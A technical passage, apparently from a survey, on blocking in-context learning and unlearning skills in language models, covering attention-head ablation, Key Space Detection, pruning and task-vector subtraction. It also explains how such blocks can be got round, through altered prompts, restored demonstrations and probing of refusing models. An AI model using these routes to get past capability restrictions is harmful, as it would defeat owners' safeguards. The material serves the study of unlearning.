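$$P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head output} = \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

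Next, they switched off between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by fixing each head's output at its average, starting with the highest-scoring heads of one kind. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used for scoring, and switched off random heads for comparison.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both function-vector and induction scores. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads score higher on induction than about 90–95% of all heads, and the top induction heads rank similarly high on function-vector score. Removing induction heads can therefore also remove part of the task signal. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, keeping the top 2% of one kind of head when they removed the other.

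Removing function-vector heads substantially reduced few-shot accuracy with or without the control. Removing induction heads also reduced it somewhat without the control, but with the control, it did about as little damage as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. The difference in effect between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt plot accuracy against the share of heads removed for each model, so there is no single figure for the drop in accuracy.

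*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, switching off three or more induction heads lowered the share of letter patterns such as XHXH that the model detected by about 76 percentage points. But induction heads detect repetition, and Doan and colleagues did not spare those that also carry a task signal. As they switched off more heads, the model began to produce broken output. An owner who sees accuracy collapse should therefore check whether the model can still write normally before concluding that it has lost the ability to do a particular task.

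The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that each apply 36 layers to a text and were trained on the same data. One was a standard network, one had grown from four layers by duplicating blocks during training, and one ran the same eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. But removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one, so an owner would have to repeat the search for each architecture.

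### Heads that work against the right answer

Some heads that respond to the task lower the probability of the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models prompts such as "2,7,A 1,4,B 5,6,A 3,1,B 4,5,". The hidden rule here labels a pair A if its numbers add up to more than 7. Wang calls heads that support the right label "writers" and heads that suppress it "cancellers". Across two families of rules, removing the writers lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 23.4 percentage points, and removing the cancellers raised it by 2.4 to 6.8 points.

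An owner who removed heads with a large effect, without checking its direction, could make a model better at the task they wanted to block. Removing both writers and cancellers could also hide the effect of each. In one of Wang's six settings, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Heads can also change roles between tasks. One group of cancellers supported the right answer when the task was to give a word's opposite.

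The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. If Wang drew the numbers and rules evenly, always giving the more common label would be right about 61% of the time for one family of rules and 71% for the other. The unmodified models scored 55–61% and 55–56%, respectively. Some of the changes in accuracy may therefore come from a change in how often the models give each label.

### Removing the heads that translation needs

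Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied whole sentences in 20 directions, between English and ten other languages that did not include German. They divided translation into two parts, writing in the right language and preserving the source's meaning. To find the heads for language, they replaced the answers in the demonstrations with correct translations into other languages, and to find those for meaning, they used unrelated sentences in the right language. They then measured how far each head's normal output restored the probability of the correct next token. In both cases only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and the two sets were mostly different.

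Removing about 1% of the heads sharply reduced translation quality in Gemma-3-12B, but removing random heads did not. Without the language heads, the model mixed several languages when translating into a language other than English. Removing the meaning heads often made it repeat the source or translate badly.

Sia and colleagues had found no such small group. When they trained a model to switch off the heads it didn't need for translation, it switched off only about 10% of its heads. Both findings can be true if many heads help to write a translation but few carry the signal to translate.

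Lasnier and colleagues found the heads using demonstrations but tested their removal with a plain instruction. The same heads evidently matter for both kinds of prompt. This is a bigger problem for blocking learning from examples, because removing the heads would violate ICLGuard's third requirement, that ordinary requests still work. Removing them would come closer to removing the skill itself, which other methods attempt by changing feed-forward neurons or subtracting weight changes.

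Experiments by Brinton and colleagues suggest that the damage also extends beyond translation. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to translation into each of eight languages. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they removed ten random heads from the same layers. Removing the translation heads also weakened the models' preference for right answers over wrong ones in multiple-choice questions more than random removal did. It had a smaller effect on grammar judgements.

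### Removing a direction instead of a head

Laiyk and colleagues used a finer tool. They computed a function vector for translation, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction *u*, and removed that direction from the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot u)\,u$$

Setting α = 1 removes the component of *h* along *u* and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged, whereas removing a head deletes everything the head contributes.

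This lowered the rank of the correct translation among the possible next tokens. Across 11 benchmarks and three models, accuracy fell in only 5 of 33 comparisons, and by at most 3 points. This appears to be the closest published result to a selective block, but it acts on translation in general. A vector from English-to-German examples also affected translation into other languages, probably because the same heads are involved. Six to eight of the ten highest-scoring heads for each translation direction were common to all the directions compared.

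The test was also narrow. Laiyk and colleagues used single words and prompts without demonstrations, and looked only at the first token of each answer. A change in rank from 5,000 to 10,000 would count heavily in their measure but make no difference to a user. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, so they don't show whether the models could still write summaries or learn other tasks from examples.

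Some geometry shows why it is hard to isolate one language pair this way. If two task signals have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is *c*, removing the direction of the first leaves the second with length

$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

For the most important meaning head in Gemma-3-12B, Lasnier and colleagues found cosines of around 0.9 between translation directions that share a source or target language. If English–German and English–French have a cosine of 0.9, removing the English–German signal would leave the English–French signal with about 44% of its length.

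The most important language head looks more promising. Its outputs were similar for translation directions with the same target language, but when the target languages differed, the similarity mostly dropped to the level of unrelated text. Removing the signal for German might therefore leave translation into French nearly intact. It would presumably affect French-to-German translation as much as English-to-German, and perhaps any other task with German answers. The model's owner might accept these side effects, but no one appears to have tested removing the signal for a single language.

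### Suppressing a task subspace

A model may represent several tasks as directions that span a subspace, such as a plane, and one can suppress the whole subspace. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) does this in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. In one experiment, each sequence is a series of rolls of a biased die, and the model has to infer the bias to predict the next roll. In the others, it has to infer the transition probabilities of a Markov chain or the weights of a linear regression. Three main tasks, such as three particular dice, supplied 90% of the training sequences, and many minor tasks supplied the rest.

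For each main task *k*, they defined a task vector as the average hidden state on that task minus the average over all tasks, once the model has seen plenty of context:

$$\theta_k = E[h \mid \text{task } k] - E[h]$$

The three vectors sum to zero, so they lie in a plane. Yan and colleagues suppressed the part of each hidden state in that plane and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They also searched the directions at right angles to the plane for those that matter for less familiar tasks, and suppressed these separately. In the table, 100% means that the model lost everything it normally gains from context:

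| Experiment | Plane suppressed: main tasks | Plane suppressed: unfamiliar tasks | Other directions suppressed: main tasks | Other directions suppressed: unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing the plane ruined the model's predictions on the three main tasks, and in two experiments made them worse than with no context. It did little harm to predictions on tasks the model had not seen in training. Suppressing the other directions had the opposite effect. These models evidently have two separable ways of using context, one that retrieves a familiar task and one that works out a new task from the data.

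Translation must depend heavily on retrieval, because sixteen sentence pairs cannot teach a model German. Blocking retrieval could therefore stop translation while leaving the model able to learn an invented labelling rule. But the owner also wants to keep other familiar tasks, and Yan and colleagues suppressed all three main tasks together and did not report removing one while keeping the other two.

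This should work fairly well in the ideal case, where the three vectors have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. Removing the direction of the first reduces its signal to zero, while the other two become 13% shorter and still point in different directions. The vectors for similar translation tasks are much closer together, which is why the cosines above matter.

Yan and colleagues also examined 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on tasks such as translating a word into French or giving its opposite. Prompts for familiar tasks again moved towards the matching task vector as the number of demonstrations grew, most clearly in the middle layers. The researchers did not suppress anything in these models and list such tests as future work.

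### Which layers to train and what to measure

No published work appears to use these findings to block one chosen generative task. The relevant heads are used for several languages and respond to instructions as well as demonstrations, and hardly any of the tests for side effects involve writing free text. An owner can still use the findings to decide where to place an adapter and to check what it did.

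Sia and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on one layer at a time in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, using 800 sentence pairs, too few to teach a language. The adapters that improved translation most were in the early to middle layers, often near the start of the steep rise in the masking test. Adapters in late layers had much less effect on translation into French. The researchers adapted the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, and found this more effective than adapting the query, key and value matrices, which ICLGuard adapts.

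If LLaMA-13B recognises translation at the same relative depth as LLaMA-7B, it does so by about layers 16–23 of its 40. An owner could compare an adapter on the layers up to that point with one on all 40, and could also try the combining matrix. It is an open question whether the layers where training most improves translation are also the best ones for blocking it.

The guarded model's output would give a first indication of which part failed. Text in a mixture of languages would suggest that the model had lost the language signal, and repetition of the English would suggest that it had lost the meaning signal. Repeated English is ambiguous for ICLGuard, because suppressing the first German tokens could also make the model copy the English.

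A more direct test is to put the task signal back. Lasnier and colleagues recorded the average outputs of about 1% of the heads of each kind on prompts with demonstrations. They added these outputs to a model that saw only a source sentence, without instructions or examples, and it translated about as well as it did with an instruction. An owner could record the same outputs in the original model and add them to the guarded one. If German translation returned, the adapter had blocked recognition and left the skill in place. If it did not return, the adapter might have damaged the skill, or it might have changed the guarded model's hidden states so much that the recorded signal no longer worked in it. Repeating the test with English-to-French translation would help distinguish the two explanations.

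## Removing the skill itself instead of its use from examples

ICLGuard aims to block learning from demonstrations without affecting plain requests, which may suit an owner who still wants to offer translation on request. But the block is of little use if people can get the same result by asking, so an owner who wants no German translations at all, or no propaganda, needs to remove the skill itself.

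One way to try to remove the skill itself is to remove attention heads. Most research on removing skills changes other parts of the network, and it covers coding and mathematics more often than translation.

### Neuron Adjust

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward module as well as attention. In its basic form, the module turns a token's hidden state *z* into

$$W_{down}\, f(W_{up}\, z)$$

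$W_{up}$ produces several thousand numbers called pre-activations, one for each neuron. The function *f* turns negative values into zero or small numbers, and $W_{down}$ combines the results into an update to the hidden state. Llama and other newer models also multiply each neuron's output by another number, but the idea is the same.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, propose two methods that act on these neurons and need no training. They began by looking at single neurons in Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. Two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers, so switching them off would probably damage arithmetic as well. Their method Neuron Adjust therefore changes a neuron's value only when that value looks typical of the unwanted skill:

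1. Run the model on examples of the unwanted skill and of a skill worth keeping. For each neuron, record the mean and standard deviation of the pre-activation on the unwanted skill ($\mu_f$, $\sigma_f$) and on the other one ($\mu_r$, $\sigma_r$).
2. Rank the neurons by $\mu_f - \mu_r$ and select the top few per cent.
3. While the model is in use, take each selected neuron's current value *v* and compute its density under the two normal distributions, $p_f$ and $p_r$. If $p_r$ is at least as large as $p_f$, leave the value alone.
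4. Otherwise, with probability $p_f/(p_f + p_r)$, replace the value with

$$\mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on coding, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on mathematics. A value of 2.5 has a density of 0.484 under the coding distribution and 0.018 under the mathematics distribution, so the method has about a 97% chance of replacing it. The value is one standard deviation above the coding mean, so its replacement is −1, one standard deviation below the mathematics mean. The new value is ordinary for a mathematics problem but no longer carries the neuron's information about the code.

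### Key Space Detection

Neuron Adjust considers each neuron separately. Key Space Detection considers all the neurons in a layer together. Their outputs form a list of numbers *k*, which Li and colleagues call the key vector. To set up the block, an owner runs the model on examples of the unwanted skill, records the key vector at the last token of each, and computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of every neuron *i*. These define a box, which contains a key vector only if

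$$|k_i - \mu_i| < \alpha\,\sigma_i \quad \text{for every neuron } i$$

where α sets the size of the box. At each step of generation, the method checks the last layer's key vector. If it is inside the box, generation stops and the user gets the message "Your query is not valid."

Suppose that on coding questions, neuron 1 has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and neuron 2 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With α = 3, the box runs from 0.4 to 1.6 for neuron 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for neuron 2.

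| Prompt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function that reverses a list | 1.2 | 0.6 | Inside the box, so generation stops |
| How many apples are left? | 1.3 | 1.1 | Outside, because of neuron 2 |
| Name the capital of Peru | 0.1 | 0.5 | Outside, because of neuron 1 |

Neuron Adjust might change neuron 1 on the apple question, because the neuron's value there is typical of coding. Key Space Detection leaves the question alone. Any prompt that stays outside the box gets exactly the original model's output, whereas ICLGuard needs protective losses to get close to that. An owner can't tell from this guarantee how many legitimate prompts fall inside the box.

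A real box has far more dimensions. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and a single one outside its range is enough to let a prompt through. In that model's last layer, a box with α = 15 around school mathematics problems contained nearly all of them, and no coding questions fell inside until α exceeded 20. If the neurons' outputs were independent and normally distributed, α = 5 would have contained about 99% of the problems. The outputs of single neurons evidently vary much more than a normal distribution predicts, so an owner has to find α by trial. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to choose it.

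Neither method changes the model's weights. Both are extra code that runs alongside the model, and Key Space Detection is a filter that reads the model's internal state instead of the user's text. Setting up either method for Llama-3-8B took under 15 minutes on one graphics card, which makes them attractive to an owner who runs the model as a service. Like other filters, they can't protect a model whose weights have been published.

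### Results on coding, mathematics and seven languages

Li and colleagues tested both methods on four models with 2 to 70 billion weights. They used MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, MBPP+, which checks the same programs with 35 times as many test cases, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In most tests, Key Space Detection lowered the score on the unwanted skill by more than 80% of its original value and other scores by less than 10%. They also used it to block coding and mathematics together in Llama-3-70B:

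| Test | Original | Both skills blocked | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 47.5% | 8.1% | 83% |
| MBPP (coding) | 61.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 51.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 64.9% | 64.8% | 0.2% |

Because the method either stops a prompt or leaves it alone, the relative loss is roughly the share of solvable prompts that it stopped. It did not stop about one in six solvable mathematics problems, and the model performed as well on those as before.

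Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report the best result, which inflates these figures. They also set α so that Key Space Detection would forget at least as much as the best version of Neuron Adjust, so its lead in forgetting is partly by design. The comparison of side effects is more informative, and Key Space Detection did better there too.

The language experiment used MLQA, in which the model answers questions about a passage in English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Vietnamese or Chinese. The researchers made Llama-3-8B forget one language at a time. Neuron Adjust did this fairly cleanly for English, Spanish and Hindi, but when the target was German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, scores in one or more of the other languages also fell substantially. Li and colleagues suggest that the model uses some of the same neurons for these languages. Key Space Detection had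 less effect on the other languages.

Both methods probably failed to remove a language. The MMLU score fell by less than 5% after each removal, including the removal of English. MMLU is in English, so a model that had lost English could not have answered its questions. The methods seem to have stopped the model from answering questions about MLQA passages in a given language, which is a much narrower target.

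This matters for translation because a box built from German passages might not contain a prompt that ends with an English sentence to be translated into German. An owner would need to build the box from such prompts, worded in many ways, and check that prompts for translation into French and Dutch fall outside it.

### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, remove neurons permanently, so their method also works on published weights. They score each neuron by comparing the average size of its output *a* on the unwanted skill with its average size on the data worth keeping:

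$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean of } |a| \text{ on unwanted data}}{\text{mean of } |a| \text{ on retained data} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They set the weights of the highest-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons to zero, recompute the scores and repeat. Recomputing helps because other neurons sometimes take over the work of removed ones.

For OPT-6.7B, the aim was to remove coding ability while keeping performance on general text. When accuracy at predicting code fell by about 35%, accuracy on general text fell by 5%. When code accuracy fell by about 80%, general text accuracy fell by 20%. The code figures measure how well the model predicts the next token of existing code, not whether it can write a working program. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code in general, which suggests that removing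 one language pair while keeping the rest may also be hard.

Li and colleagues used selective pruning as their baseline. It removed mathematics and kept coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense even after losing only 0.01% of its neurons, or about 46 in a model like Llama-3-8B. They suggest that coding and mathematics share neurons, which fits the Gemma neurons described above. But sharing alone doesn't explain why pruning could remove mathematics and keep coding but not the reverse.

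Pochinkov and Schoots also ask whether their method removes knowledge of coding or only the ability to handle prompts that look like code, but they don't answer the question. The MMLU result after "forgetting" English suggests that the same question applies to Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection.

### Subtracting a weight change

Another group of methods first makes the model better at the unwanted skill. The owner fine-tunes a copy of the model on the skill and takes the difference between the new and old weights, called a task vector:

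$$\tau = \theta_{skill} - \theta_{original}$$

Adding τ to the model improves the skill, so subtracting it should make the skill worse:

$$\theta_{edited} = \theta - \alpha\,\tau$$

In an early experiment on text, which Pochinkov and Schoots quote for comparison, subtracting such a difference from GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic comments in its output from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

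The owner still needs examples of the skill. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) get the model to write them. A search procedure tries many prompts and favours those whose outputs are relevant to the skill and different from the examples already collected. For coding, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the problems from MBPP without the solutions and collected 1,009 distinct programs, compared with the 374 solutions the dataset supplies.

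Text from the model may also make the removal more precise. In a separate experiment on toxic language, Xie and colleagues trained some adapters on the model's own outputs and others on outside text. Both reduced toxicity to about the same level, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 7.2 to 7.8 with the model's own outputs and to 10.4 with outside text. ICLGuard instead uses sampled text to mark what the model should keep.

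Xie and colleagues then alternate subtraction with repair. They train a LoRA adapter on the generated programs and subtract it. Next they train a new adapter on mathematics problems and add it, and finally they train another coding adapter on the updated model and subtract that. After *t* rounds, the weights are

$$\Phi^{(t)} = \Phi_0 - \mu_0\,\Delta_{forget}^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\lambda_i\,\Delta_{retain}^{(i)} - \mu_i\,\Delta_{forget}^{(i)}\right)$$

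where each Δ is the weight change from one adapter, and μ and λ set how strongly to apply it. For coding, one round was enough:

| Step | MBPP+ (coding) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3% | 74.4% |
| Subtract coding change × 4 | 4.5% | 59.6% |
| Add mathematics change × 1 | 8.5% | 68.2% |
| Subtract new coding change × 0.4 | 0.0% | 65.1% |

The paper's main comparison gives the original MBPP+ score as 56.6%, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the conclusion. The method wiped out the coding score, but it also lowered the mathematics score by more than 9 points, about seven times the standard error. The drop came even though the researchers had trained the model on GSM8K's training problems to protect that skill. They describe the removal as precise and say it doesn't harm unrelated skills, but these figures don't support that description.

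The same experiment on Mistral-7B also reduced the coding score to zero, but the GSM8K mathematics score rose from 37.6% to 44.1%, presumably because the model was trained on mathematics. The GSM8K score therefore reflects new learning as well as preserved skill. An owner would need to test skills that received no repair, which the coding experiment does not do.

### Skills that overlap

Subtraction has an obvious weakness when two skills use similar weight changes. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, addressed it by removing the shared part before subtracting. If *v* is a direction in the weights used by the unwanted task and *u* is one used by a similar task, they subtract only

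$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

which is at a right angle to *u*. They tested this on Llama 2 70B, with GSM8K as the target and simple arithmetic as the similar task:

| Target and method | GSM8K | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.3% | 99.1% |
| Remove GSM8K, plain subtraction | 1.7% | 63.3% |
| Remove GSM8K, shared part spared | 8.7% | 95.6% |
| Remove arithmetic, plain subtraction | 8.7% | 2.8% |
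| Remove arithmetic, shared part spared | 46.1% | 82.5% |

Sparing the shared part worked when GSM8K was the target, but it mostly failed to remove arithmetic, because GSM8K requires almost everything the model needs for arithmetic. English-to-German translation could pose the same problem. Brinton and colleagues propose that a model translates by combining a general ability to read English with a general ability to write German. If so, sparing both would leave very little to subtract.

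The most thorough test of how subtraction affects other skills comes from robotics. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and instructions, so their results don't transfer directly to text. They subtracted the task vector of each of ten skills in turn and measured all ten skills each time. In five cases, the target skill's success rate fell to 15% or less while the other skills were moderately preserved. In three cases, subtraction failed to remove the target skill, and in the other two, all ten skills collapsed.

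They then retested the five successful removals from new starting positions. Each removed skill failed in all 20 attempts, but the other skills kept on average only 52% of their original success rate. This average ranged from 78% for the best removal to 4% for the worst, and every removal seriously harmed at least one skill that seemed unrelated. When two skills were removed together, the remaining skills fell to 10%, and with three or more removed, the robot could do nothing.

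Similarity between task vectors did not predict this damage. The vectors were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of only 0.011. Xie and colleagues had relied on a similar observation when they merged their coding and mathematics adapters without further precautions. They measured an overlap of 0.04 for coding, and they describe the scale as running from 0 to 1. But the measure divides by the number of directions compared, which was eight, so two identical sets of directions would score only 1/√8 ≈ 0.35. Two random sets in 4,096 dimensions, the width of their model, would score about 0.016. The adapters may therefore have overlapped more than 0.04 suggests, and the robot results show that low overlap offers little protection anyway.

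Examples of the skills to be kept helped the robot more. The researchers removed one skill in two ways, by subtraction and by training on examples of both the unwanted and the wanted skills. The robot succeeded at its other skills in 74% of attempts after subtraction and 88% after training, compared with 93% when nothing was removed.

### Removing one programming language

Perl, Python and Bash are related programming languages, so removing one of them resembles removing one language pair. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove Perl from Qwen3-8B while keeping Python and Bash. They mainly used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a model so that its hidden states on unwanted text move towards a random direction.

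When training changed all 36 layers, the model's Perl score declined slowly, then fell from 46% to 11% of test problems solved within six training steps, which made it hard to stop at the right point. When training changed only one layer, it could be stopped in all five runs at a point where the model had lost at least half its Perl score with little measured damage elsewhere. Changing more layers allowed this in at most two of five runs. These removals were shallow, however, since fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of what the model had lost.

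Adding Bash to the retained data did not protect it. In all five runs, the damage to Bash exceeded the limit before Perl performance had fallen far enough. Si and colleagues had more success when they protected film-review sentiment with real film reviews, but their block covered only prompts with demonstrations. Removing a skill altogether may make it harder to preserve related skills.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a method that locates the components behind a capability, finds the directions they use, and changes those directions while avoiding ones that matter for general performance. The method reportedly preserves considerably more general ability than training the whole network, especially when the forgetting is strong. Proud and Fram tested four other methods that target specific parts of a network, and none convincingly beat untargeted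 changes. They did not test this one, so the two results don't conflict.

### Silent failure and visible refusal

Once a skill has been removed, a model asked to use it can fail silently, giving a wrong or garbled answer, or refuse openly. Neuron Adjust, pruning and weight subtraction cause silent failure, as ICLGuard does, while Key Space Detection makes the model refuse.

A silent failure can mislead the user. Somebody who asks for a German translation often can't read German, and may send a fluent but wrong one to a customer. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) took models that had unlearned dangerous biology and asked them about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. After RMU, the model invented a description of the drug. After another method, it repeated meaningless tokens, which is less useful but also less dangerous, because nobody would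 believe it.

*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual definition of unlearning permits invented answers, since a model that had never seen the data might also invent them. It suggests adding a weight change trained on "I don't know" answers. Users who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but attackers also learn which attempts have failed. A refusal worded as "Your query is not valid" wrongly suggests that the user made a mistake, when the owner has blocked the task.

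The two kinds of failure also distort evaluation in different ways. A broken model can pass a test that only checks whether the right answer has disappeared. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a small Llama model that did well on standard forgetting metrics but had begun to repeat the word "always". The paper recommends that a second language model rate each answer for fluency and for how far it differs from the original. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning", warns that forgetting metrics reward more reliable suppression of output instead of a closer match to a model retrained without the data.

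Refusals have the opposite problem, because they can hide a skill that is still there. Gu and colleagues found that a method based on training the model to answer "I don't know" produced many refusals, while the model still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. They propose asking again after each refusal and multiplying the two rates:

$$\text{stable refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refused at first}}{\text{all questions}} \times \frac{\text{refused both times}}{\text{refused at first}}$$

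If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and then answers 20 of those 80 when asked again, its rate is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

The researchers also added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions. Some damaged models chose it often, but they were responding to its position rather than honestly admitting ignorance. Those models went on choosing it after the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California".

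Proud and Fram tested for hidden knowledge more directly. They trained two models to refuse questions about geography, such as the capital of Canada, and both refused all 159 test questions. The researchers then had a weaker model propose answers and asked the refusing models whether each one was correct. When the right answer was among the proposals, the refusing models picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the unmodified model. This shows that a model can refuse every question and still have almost all of the knowledge. An attacker would have gained nothing from this method, however, because the weaker model's most frequent answer was right about as often overall.

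An owner could test translation in the same way, by giving the model several German versions of a sentence and asking which is correct. A model that refuses or fails to translate but picks the right version still has much of the skill.

### Retesting with demonstrations

None of the papers that introduced the text methods reports a test in which the researchers removed a skill and then put worked examples of it back into the prompt:

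| Method | Skills removed | Retest with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection | Coding, mathematics, reading in seven languages | None reported; five examples for MMLU only |
| Selective pruning | Predicting code, toxic language | None reported |
| Reveal and Release | Coding, toxic language, finding people's names in text | None reported; number of examples in test prompts not given |
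| UNLEARN | Mathematics, arithmetic, question answering | None reported; number of examples in test prompts not given |
| Weight subtraction in robots | Ten movements of a robot arm | Not applicable, since the prompts contain no worked examples |

The eight Perl examples in Proud and Fram's experiment are not an exception, because they used them to fine-tune the model.

Key Space Detection seems particularly likely to fail such a test. Demonstrations change the hidden state at the end of a prompt, and one neuron outside its range is enough to let the prompt through. An owner could include few-shot prompts when building the box, but that would enlarge it, so it would also catch more legitimate requests. If a method that changes weights mainly stopped the model from recognising the task, demonstrations might bring back part of the skill.

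Tests of this kind exist for factual knowledge, with mixed results. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), five demonstrations did not restore what the model Yi-6B had forgotten. *RepSelect* (2026) put five and then ten related examples before questions on topics that models had unlearned, and the models' scores were mostly higher with ten. A removed translation skill may be easier to bring back than a removed fact, because sixteen sentence pairs can show a model what to do with German it still knows, whereas a fact is either in the examples or not.

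## Checking whether the block holds

Si and colleagues retested ICLGuard with altered prompts only on financial sentiment, so those results are the best available guide to how the translation block might fail.

### Altered prompts

ICLGuard trains the block only on prompts with 16 demonstrations, a bare template and the default label words, but users can write their prompts differently. Si and colleagues tested the guarded LLaMA-13B with three unfamiliar templates, other label words ("terrible" and "good" for "negative" and "positive") and fewer or more demonstrations. The table gives the highest accuracy they report for each kind of change. It also includes LLaMA-7B, where the block was weak even with the standard prompt.

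| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, original, standard prompt | 80% | 100% |
| 13B, guarded, standard prompt | 31% | none |
| 13B, guarded, unfamiliar template | 46% | 27% |
| 13B, guarded, other label words | 17% | none |
| 13B, guarded, 4 demonstrations | 52% | 40% |
| 7B, guarded, standard prompt | 51% | 40% |

The last column divides the guarded model's accuracy above chance by the original model's. Chance is about 33% with three labels, so the value for 4 demonstrations is (52 − 33.3)/(80 − 33.3) = 0.40. The original model's 80% was measured with 16 demonstrations in the standard template. If the original scores lower with only 4, the block removed less than the table suggests.

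Si and colleagues consider these accuracies too low to be useful to an attacker. That is reasonable if the attacker needs the right label for one sentence, but less so if they want an average over many, such as a political group's tweets. Suppose a classifier gives the right label 52% of the time and each of the two wrong labels 24% of the time. If the true share of positive tweets rises from 30% to 50%, the share the classifier labels positive rises from 32.4% to 38%. Over 10,000 tweets, chance would almost never produce such a shift, so a block that leaves accuracy at about 50% makes the attacker's task harder but doesn't prevent it.

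The accuracy figures could also be misleading in the other direction. If half of the test sentences were neutral, a model that always answered "neutral" would score 50% without any skill. Averaging the accuracies for the three labels would remove this problem, since a constant answer would then always score 33%. The same check would show whether the 17% comes from a model that can no longer do the task or from one that still detects the right label and gives a different one.

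The result with 4 demonstrations points to a difficulty in ICLGuard's goal. The guarded model should fail with 16 demonstrations and behave normally with none, so its behaviour has to change somewhere in between. Training the adapter only on prompts with 16 demonstrations does not specifically teach the model to change at the first one. This could matter for translation, where a single example may be enough to show the model what the user wants. Training on prompts with varying numbers of demonstrations might help, but Si and colleagues did not try it.

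### Whether a prompt can bring the skill back

Owners who remove a skill altogether face a related problem. Shumailov and colleagues use the term "ununlearning" for the return of removed knowledge through the prompt. If *M* is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after removal and $\hat{X}$ the queries that the owner wants to block, ununlearning succeeds when

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

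Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a tiger, which a user can redefine from features the model still knows. They call the concept a theorem and the features axioms. The model's owner has to keep the axioms because permitted theorems are also built from them. The researchers conclude that owners also need to filter prompts and answers, but expect filters to have limits because the meaning of a query can depend on its context.

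The argument is weak for an isolated fact, such as an author's date of birth. No combination of other facts yields the date, so the user has to supply it, which requires already knowing it.

Translation between two languages that the model still knows is more like the tiger example. If Brinton and colleagues are right that it combines general reading and writing abilities, which most owners would want to keep, the demonstrations only need to convey that the model should write the same thing in German. In that case, an owner can't count on removing translation while leaving English and German intact.

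All of this assumes that the model can still learn freely from its prompt, which ICLGuard tries to prevent for the chosen task. O'Brien and colleagues offer evidence that training can restrict this ability. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology and put a passage containing the answer before each one. Models whose training data had been filtered answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not. Circuit breaking trains adapters that push a model's internal activations on unwanted text away from their original direction, while preserving them on other text.

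In a separate test, O'Brien and colleagues put 16 question–answer pairs into the prompt, the same number as in ICLGuard. Filtering alone resisted these prompts less well than circuit breaking, but the two together resisted them well. No defence withstood further training combined with a passage that contained the answer.

### When the prompt should still work

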